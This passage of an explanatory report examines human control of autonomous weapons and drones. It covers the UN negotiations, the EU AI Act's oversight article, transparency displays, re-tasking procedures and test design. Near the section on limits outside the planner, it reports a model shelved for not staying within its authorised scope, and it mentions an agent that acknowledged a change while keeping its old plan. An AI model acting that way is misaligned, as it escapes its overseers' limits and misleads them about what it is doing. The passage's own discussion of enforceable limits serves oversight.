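Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes this relationship as a starting point for autonomous and opaque AI in medicine and war. He wants people to stop thinking of themselves as "users" or "deployers" of such systems and to become their handlers. By his definition, an AI system adapts to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, so it will probably always be somewhat unpredictable. People who rely on it therefore need training, sensitivity and judgement as well as a list of dos and don'ts. He argues that the change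 of role also makes it clearer who is responsible when something goes wrong, and so would help close "responsibility gaps", where nobody seems to answer for a machine's actions.

A handler also has to know what kind of trust the system deserves. Wood uses Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's distinction between performance trust, which is trust that something is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which is trust that it is sincere and ethical. A weapon may find and hit enemy vehicles reliably without checking for civilians nearby. Another may strike less reliably because its designers made it hold back when civilians might be at risk. The first deserves more performance trust, but the second may be the better weapon under the laws of war, which often require forces not to attack.

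The analogy is weaker for systems that change quickly. A dog changes little from day to day, while a software update can alter a drone overnight and make months of experience with it misleading. A handler also usually works with one dog, whereas an operator may have five drones that all make the same mistake in fog. Wood accepts that machines differ from animals in important ways and wants to drop the parts of the analogy that don't fit. He eventually wants people to regard these systems as collaborators. That could weaken the advantage he claims for the handler model, since people normally share responsibility with a collaborator, and a machine can't bear any.

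### Where the four views differ

| View | When people exercise control | Is live intervention necessary? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and tracing | During design, training and use | Only if the system would otherwise miss relevant reasons | Someone in design or use who understands the system and their own role |
| Appropriate human judgment | At whatever stage suits the weapon | Not always | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon |
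| Meaningful human command | Mainly when giving orders and limits, then by monitoring | Not for every action | The commander |
| Humans as handlers | While training with the system and deciding when to use it | The analogy leaves this open | The handler |

Suppose the drone is behind the ridge, out of radio contact, when a ranger reports that a helicopter is about to fly through the area. Under mission command, the drone is still following valid orders, and the commander answers for having given them. Under the tracking condition, control has lapsed unless the drone can detect the helicopter itself, because otherwise it can't respond to a strong new reason to leave. A handler would have to explain why they let the drone go out of range.

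This gap becomes more serious the longer the orders have to last. If events have a 1% chance each minute of making an order wrong, the order has a 98% chance of still being right after two minutes, 90% after ten and 55% after an hour. A commander who wants at least 90% confidence should give the drone orders that expire after about ten minutes unless someone renews them. Control by prior orders is easier to defend for an interceptor that flies for two minutes than for a weapon that circles for an hour looking for targets.

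### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been arguing about the same questions at the United Nations in Geneva. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 member states. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (2026) reports that any one of them can block an agreement because decisions require consensus.

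From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair kept revising. The draft used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in place of "meaningful human control". In *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Reaching Critical Will, an organisation that monitors disarmament talks, reports that the chair raised a central question about the new phrase: whether it allowed people to exercise control indirectly in some cases, before the weapon selects its target. This is the same disagreement about timing that separates command from live control.

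The December 2025 draft of the *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) permitted the use of autonomous weapons only in accordance with international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, and barred states from making, acquiring or transferring any that could not comply. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair moved human judgement and control from the part restating existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move suggests that control might be an additional duty, which several states were unwilling to accept.

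### What the experts adopted in September

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks, shows how the chair reached a compromise in the final session, which ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On 3 September he removed the paragraph on manufacturing and transfer. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. He also changed a requirement that people understand the weapon to one that its use and effects "can be understood", since nobody can guarantee that a person understands something. The new wording is easier to satisfy, but a weapon would fail the tracing condition if its crew could have understood it but didn't.

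The experts adopted their report by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. The chair had proposed that evening to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline, which probably explains the difference.

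A week later, the chair summarised the agreed elements for the states preparing the review conference, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026):

- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system
- confirmation that international humanitarian law applies, with related prohibitions and regulations
- a requirement for human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict
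- measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, based on the requirement that its use and expected effects can be understood
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The adopted text appears to use the phrase "control and human judgment", without "context-appropriate". Türkiye's delegate used that phrase just before adoption, according to the United Nations transcript of the last formal session. She also said for the record that it creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. On Türkiye's interpretation, a weapon may still perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has approved in advance, which is close to meaningful human command.

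The description of autonomous weapons depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets from a class of targets. If officers send a weapon to attack a particular formation of vehicles, they have chosen the group themselves. If they send it to attack any armoured vehicle it finds in a valley, the weapon determines which objects to attack, and the description covers that weapon. A farmer's tractor that enters the valley after launch could then become a target without anyone having considered it.

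Human Rights Watch welcomed parts of the report but objected to several late changes, and blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, to ethical considerations, and to design and development. These cuts directly affect tracking and tracing. It is harder to hold a person responsible for an attack if nobody can reconstruct how the weapon chose its target. Leaving out design is also serious, because designers determine many of the reasons a weapon can respond to, and they do so before any commander uses it. The general requirement that people can understand a weapon's effects partly overlaps with the dropped references, but gives engineers much less to test.

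### The November mandate

The experts recommended that the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026, endorse the agreed elements and decide how the work should continue. Anews reports that the conference gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The states have therefore neither agreed to negotiate a treaty nor ruled one out. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* (2026), some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the states settled on "develop".

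UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed negotiations. Austria had already warned in September that another mandate limited to discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a binding instrument that prohibits autonomous weapons if their effects are unpredictable or if they are designed or used to target people directly. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. In its August working paper, the ICRC urged states not to weaken the description of autonomous weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) supported negotiations based on the experts' text and called the November mandate "watered-down". It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people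 or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous systems.

A ban on targeting people would avoid some of the argument about how much control is enough, because it would apply however well the operator supervised the weapon. The argument would remain for weapons aimed at vehicles with people inside.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal for binding rules, Khaama Press reports. Russia agrees that human control is important for complying with the law, but argues that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of control. It also claims that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States prefer national guidelines, and that Washington sought flexibility on human judgement in the September text.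 These states have a reasonable point that one form of control can't suit every weapon. But if each government defines control for itself, outsiders have little basis for saying that any of them has failed to exercise it.

Published counts of supporters vary because they measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them members of the convention. Khaama Press reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules in November. The ICRC cites the 163 states that backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. Even the lowest figure includes more than half of the convention's members, but a majority is not enough under the consensus rule.

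### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

For civilian systems, the European Union has already written human oversight into law, although the main duties do not apply yet. Article 14 of its AI Act (2024) covers high-risk systems, such as certain software for hiring staff or assessing creditworthiness. Providers must design these so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system has to enable the people overseeing it to:

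- understand its capabilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

This list emphasises live intervention more than the US directive does. A stop button has to leave the system in a safe state, which for a drone would mean hovering or landing, since cutting the motors would drop it on whatever was below. Under the Act, the provider builds the means of oversight, and the organisation using the system has to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This resembles Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' requirement that responsibility match ability and authority.

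Awareness of automation bias is probably the hardest item to achieve. All the testers in Anthropic's coding experiment could have refused the dangerous command, but only 13.6% did. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer independently had the same 13.6% chance of catching an error, the pair would still catch only about 25% of errors. However, two tired people looking at the same convincing match are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

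Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act excludes systems used only for military or defence purposes, so Article 14 would not apply to a weapon like Patriot. It is less certain whether Article 14 applies to the search drone. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services, but drones themselves come under aviation law, and most of the Act does not apply directly to them. Article 14 might cover the drone's software when it recommends searching the valley before the ridge, but only if regulators regard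 that recommendation as part of dispatching the rescuers.

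## Which design and testing practices keep the operator in control?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand, override and stop it, but engineers still have to work out what to build. For the search drone, they have to decide what the operator's screen shows, how a new order changes the drone's plan, and which limits the drone must never cross. They also have to test whether operators can use these features when they are tired and the radio link is poor.

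### Observability, predictability and directability

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) introduced the requirement that a machine be observable, predictable and directable. The search drone has a specific feature for each of these properties.

- **Observability:** the screen shows the drone's position, battery level and camera view, and how old each reading is.
- **Predictability:** the map shows the route for the next two minutes, and the drone announces any change before turning.
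- **Directability:** the operator can drag a point on the route, cancel a single manoeuvre or end the flight, using a separate control for each.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that engineers need to design in observability and directability from the beginning. Both are hard to add later, because a new screen can't display the reason for a turn if the software never recorded it.

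Johnson and colleagues aim for enough information and control, since too much information can also cause problems. To find out how much is enough, they break the task into small parts and ask who can do each part and who could help. Suppose the drone can't reliably tell a person from a deer in woodland, but the operator often can. The operator then needs to see the thermal image (observability) and know that the drone will ask before moving on (predictability), and the operator's answer has to change the drone's route (directability).

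The team used this method in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by a US military research agency in which 26 teams controlled a simulated humanoid robot. DARPA imposed a delay of at least half a second, rewarded teams for sending less data, and withheld details of the test courses. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. The team first tried recording a successful grasp and replaying it automatically. This often failed because the robot couldn't check its grip and the operator had no chance to. Showing the operator each step in advance wasn't enough, because any failure still meant abandoning the script and recording a new one.

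In the final version, the operator could pause, correct, repeat or skip any step. The robot used 50 scripts over five runs, and only half of them ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered each time. The team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. The design method may not have been responsible for the win, because the team had also put a lot of work into making the robot walk reliably.

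The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. The other 1% moved individual joints, but three of the five runs would have failed without those commands. Removing the joint controls because the operator seldom used them would have made the robot much less dependable.

### Making automation a team player

*Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) adds requirements for how teammates coordinate. The table applies the most relevant ones to the drone.

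| Challenge | Feature of the search drone |
|---|---|
| Signal when it may be unable to do its part | It warns the operator before the wind exceeds its ability to hold position |
| Reveal its status and intentions | It displays its current target and its next turn |
| Interpret the operator's signals | It holds routine questions while the operator is speaking on the radio |
| Negotiate goals | If the battery can't cover both areas, it shows what each choice would leave unsearched |
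| Help manage attention | It puts the most urgent alert first and keeps minor ones off the main screen |
| Limit the work of coordinating | It asks one question about five similar heat sources instead of five questions |

The wind warning would be more useful if it estimated the time left before the drone starts to drift, because a fixed tilt threshold doesn't account for how quickly conditions are changing. Klein and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds tend to produce alarms that are either too early or too late. Suppose the drone can tilt up to 25 degrees to hold its position, and an alarm sounds at 20. In a steady wind that requires 21 degrees of tilt, the alarm sounds continuously although nothing is getting worse. If a gust increases the tilt by one degree per second, the same alarm gives the operator only five seconds' notice.

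Klein and colleagues also point out that making a machine more adaptable can make it less predictable, so operators may become reluctant to adapt to it. If the drone learns that its operator prefers to search ridges first, it could tell the operator about the change and wait until the next flight to apply it. The drone's behavior would then not shift during a search, and the operator would have to adjust to only one announced change at a time.

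### What, why and what next

A transparency display shows the operator some of the reasons for the machine's behaviour. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a common three-level model, which the drone could use as follows.

| Level | Question | The drone's display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the machine doing? | "Flying to the valley" |
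| 2 | Why? | "Heat source beside the stream", with the image |
| 3 | What does it expect next? | "Arrival in 3 minutes. 60% chance that the source is a person" |

The first level lets the operator notice that the drone is going to the wrong place. The second lets them check the evidence, and the third lets them plan around the drone's arrival and allow for its uncertainty.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, eight of which used this model. When people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it, transparency tended to improve their awareness of the situation and their performance without increasing their workload. But the results varied with the task and with how well the information fitted into the main display.

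Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six experiments in which students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each mission, with advice from software that was right 80% of the time. The detailed display showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which factors it had considered. More detail made students faster and more accurate, and lowered their workload. The accuracy gain came only from accepting good advice. Students were no better at rejecting bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the software.

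In the first of the two new experiments, students accepted 88% of the correct recommendations with the simple display and 92% with the detailed one. Of every 100 recommendations, 80 were correct, so students accepted about three more good ones with the detailed display. That display also contained signs of the software's mistakes, because its graph lacked the symbol for any factor, such as rain, that the software had overlooked. Students still did not catch significantly more of the bad recommendations, so showing evidence of an error doesn't ensure that operators will use it.

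Operators may not look at detail that is hidden behind a button. When students could choose whether to open the detailed display, they did so on only about 41% of missions, and between a sixth and a quarter of the students never opened it.

### When more explanation hurts

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had people supervise a convoy of three vehicles while a software agent suggested route changes. The agent gave no reason, a reason such as dense fog, or a reason and the age of the report. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* reports that the agent was 66% reliable in this task, so people had to reject many of its suggestions.

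When the agent gave a reason, people were less likely to accept bad suggestions without checking. When it also gave the age of the report, this benefit reversed, and people performed worse and calibrated their trust less well. The age was relevant but ambiguous, because fog reported an hour ago may or may not have cleared. In a second experiment, people also received information about the alternative route, and the agent's reasons had little effect. Differences between individuals mattered more.

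The same behaviour can have different causes. According to *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), people who received no reasons for the advice were probably complacent, while those who received the most information were more likely overwhelmed. A design therefore needs to give complacent operators a reason to check the advice and overwhelmed operators less to read.

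Explanations can also make an unreliable machine more harmful. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* cites a target recognition study in which the most transparent display gave the best results with a reliable assistant and the worst with an unreliable one. It also cites studies with conflicting results, including one in which transparency reduced the harm from low reliability.

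The timing of an explanation may matter too. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, asked students to steer a simulated ship away from collisions using software that recommended the right direction 87.5% of the time. In one experiment, the researchers explained beforehand that the advice took account of the rules for passing other ships. These students followed the advice more often and kept a safer distance than those in an earlier study. But the earlier software had ignored those rules, so both the advice and the explanation had changed. In a second experiment, displaying the software's confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit.

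These results favour explaining the thermal camera's weaknesses to the search drone's operator before the flight, then giving one short reason for each proposal. The age of a report should appear with what it means for the search, such as "Sighting 40 minutes old. The walker could now be 2 kilometres away."

### Re-tasking the drone safely

The display also has to help when the operator changes the objective. Suppose the drone is partway through searching a ridge, with its battery at 55%, when the operator orders it to search the valley instead. Flying to the valley will use 10% of the battery, hovering or searching uses 1.5% a minute, and the drone must head home when the battery reaches 30%. A safe response has six steps.

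1. **Receive the order.** The software acknowledges it and checks its number and time, so that a delayed or repeated message can't pass for a new order.
2. **Check authority.** The software checks that the sender is allowed to redirect this flight. A ranger may be able to report a sighting without being able to move the drone.
3. **Restate the objective.** The screen outlines the valley, shows the new route and lists the limits that still apply.
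4. **Show conflicts and irreversible effects.** The screen displays "10 minutes of searching in the valley. Not enough battery to return to the ridge."
5. **Confirm when time permits.** The operator accepts, changes or cancels the plan.
6. **Act or hold.** After a "yes", the software deletes the stored ridge route and the drone flies to the valley. If the order is still unclear or nobody answers, the drone enters a safe holding state.

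The fourth step gives the operator a choice. The drone could finish the ridge first, but that would use another 12% of the battery and leave only two minutes in the valley. The operator would probably leave the ridge unfinished if the sighting were reliable, but might finish it first if the report were vague.

People already use parts of this sequence. Klein and colleagues note that teams develop ways to acknowledge a message, send back their interpretation of it and indicate that they are ready to act. In an army exercise the paper describes, a critical event appeared on a shared display, and the commander phoned a staff member to make sure he had noticed it because the display couldn't show who had seen it.

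The software should base the restated objective on the plan the drone is about to fly, not on the wording of the order. Otherwise, it could repeat the web agent's mistake and acknowledge a change while keeping the old route.

Each minute the drone waits for confirmation leaves one less minute to search the valley. A 20-second check is worth the delay, but a ten-minute wait would leave no time for the search. The holding state therefore needs a time limit, after which the drone flies home. It also has to suit the situation, because hovering is usually safe but not in the path of an approaching helicopter.

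The drone should obey an order to stop, or an urgent order to climb away from a cable, without first restating it and waiting for confirmation, because the delay could cause the harm that the operator is trying to prevent. It should show the consequences afterwards.

### Limits outside the planner

The planner, the software that chooses the drone's route, can be wrong about the objective, the operator or its own abilities. Klein and colleagues describe policies that restrict what a machine may do without changing its code or relying on its cooperation. For the drone, a separate program could check every command from the planner before it reaches the motors and block any that would cross a boundary. The planner could not change the boundary or switch off the check.

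Suppose the drone must stay 20 metres from a mapped power line. It flies towards the line at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The separate program has to allow for four distances.

- Required clearance: 20 metres
- Braking distance: 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres
- Distance flown during a half-second delay: 5 metres
- Possible error in the drone's position: 5 metres

The drone must therefore start braking 40 metres from the line. At 5 metres per second, this distance falls to 30 metres, so flying more slowly would let the drone search closer to the line without breaking the limit.

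The operator may still be able to lift a limit with a deliberate second command, but the planner should never be able to. The program that enforces the limit should alert the operator when it intervenes, since an unexplained stop looks like a fault. If the program and the planner use the same position sensor, a single bad reading could cause errors in both, and a second sensor would reduce that risk.

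Engineers can restrict software agents in a similar way, with file permissions, network rules and spending caps that the agent can't edit. Such limits matter for models like OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI shelved the model after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

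External limits can't make the drone pursue the right objective, since it can obey every limit while searching the wrong valley. A boundary around mapped power lines also won't keep it away from a cable that is missing from the map.

### Analysing decision loops before building

Engineers can look for some of these problems before writing any software. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe a method that treats the operator and the machine as two decision loops. In each loop, one side observes the situation, makes sense of it, decides and acts. The loops may run at very different speeds, and information passes between them. The method has five steps:

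1. Draw both loops side by side, showing each activity and decision.
2. Mark every point where information or a command passes between person and machine.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each of these points.
4. Rewrite the relevant failures for the particular machine and task.
5. Trace each failure back to its possible causes and forward to its effects.

Larwood and colleagues suggest examining both the person's intent and the machine's behaviour in each interaction. The person may use the machine as the designer intended, or may misuse, abuse or ignore it. The machine's behaviour includes its accuracy and any persistent bias in its errors. Analysts also ask whether the same input always gives the same output, whether a small change in input causes a large change in output, how the machine handles uncertainty, and how well it performs in conditions at the edge of its design.

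Their example is a fictional airport where an AI recommends how to fit an unplanned landing into the schedule. A real incident inspired it. In December 2023, an aircraft with a fuel emergency missed a chance to land earlier because the air traffic controller had a heavy workload. The analysts examine the point where the controller receives a recommendation and identify these possible failures.

| Failure | Possible cause | Possible effect |
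|---|---|---|
| The recommended order keeps changing | Small changes in the data alter the result | The controller stops paying attention to it |
| The controller can't understand the recommendation | The situation is at the edge of what the AI can handle | The controller ignores it, or follows it without understanding |
| Understanding it takes too long | It demands too much thought during an emergency | The AI saves no time |

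The table simplifies the example slightly, because one cause can contribute to several failures. For situations near the limits of the AI's abilities, Larwood and colleagues suggest warning the controller or designing the system to handle a wider range of conditions than it is expected to encounter. They concede that the machine may have trouble detecting those limits. For misuse and disuse, they suggest training, clearer recommendations and monitoring for unusual patterns in what operators accept.

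The same analysis would help with the search drone. Suppose the drone recommends whichever area has the higher probability, and the probability it assigns to the valley moves between 49% and 51%. The recommendation would keep changing, and the operator would soon ignore it. The designers could make the drone switch to the valley only above 60% and back to the ridge only below 40%. This would stop the constant switching but delay the drone's response to a real change, and the analysts would then have to trace the effects of that delay.

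Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method but don't test whether it finds more problems than existing methods do. They intend it to supplement human factors and safety engineering. The method also depends on what the analysts include, so quarries won't appear in either loop if nobody considers them.

### What tests need to include

Analysis on paper can't show how a tired operator will behave, so designers need to test the finished system with the people who will use it. Participants should include novices and experts, cautious and trusting operators, and people who have never worked with the designers. Tatasciore and colleagues tested students and acknowledge that experts might use the display differently.

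The objective should change at various points in the test, such as before take-off, halfway through a search and just before the drone drops its emergency pack. Some of the new orders should be mistakes or slips, which InterruptBench did not include.

The drone should also give bad advice in some trials. Detailed displays made the students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study more likely to agree with the software, so a test with only good advice would tend to favour whichever display persuaded people best.

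Testers need to make the radio link worse on purpose. DARPA's competition did this by adding a delay and limiting data. For the drone, testers could cut the link at each step of re-tasking, including after the operator confirms but before the drone replies. They could also deliver two orders in the wrong sequence to check that the drone follows the one the operator sent later.

Some tests should last for whole shifts and continue over weeks. In Tatasciore and colleagues' second experiment, the detailed display made no measurable difference in the first block of 50 missions. By the third block, people using it were faster and more accurate than those with the simple display, so a shorter test would have missed the benefit. Long use can also reveal harm. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* found that fatigue and high workload made people less accurate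 when they went back to manual control of a less automated system.

A small test may prove little, even if the drone handles every order correctly. A drone that mishandles 9.5% of new orders still has about a 5% chance of getting 30 in a row right (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300 orders without a failure. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real searches, so 300 orders from one rested operator in calm weather would not be enough.

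### The F-35 and MQ-20 demonstration

A 2026 demonstration at Edwards Air Force Base in California shows how much an integration test can leave untested. Airforce Technology reports that a pilot in an F-35 fighter used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an uncrewed aircraft, during its three-and-a-half-hour flight. The commands travelled over both a direct radio link and a beyond-line-of-sight link, but the F-35 stayed on the ground.

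The demonstration showed that the tablet, the communications and the MQ-20's autonomy software could work together, and that a pilot could send commands from that cockpit during a real flight. It is useful to test this before both aircraft are in the air, because a connection fault is much easier to deal with when the pilot isn't also flying.

The demonstration did not show whether a pilot can supervise the MQ-20 while flying the F-35, watching for threats and talking on the radio. The report gives no figures for the pilot's workload, errors or response times, and describes no changes of objective or lost links. Its account of the pilot's commands also comes from Autonodyne, which makes the tablet software.

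The Air Force plans more flight tests and will develop tactics for this kind of teaming. To test operator control, testers could have several pilots use the same tablet in a flight simulator. Halfway through the mission, they could change the target, delay the link by two seconds and have the uncrewed aircraft propose a bad route. They could then measure how often the pilots reject the route, how long the aircraft takes to follow the new order, and how well the pilots fly in the meantime.
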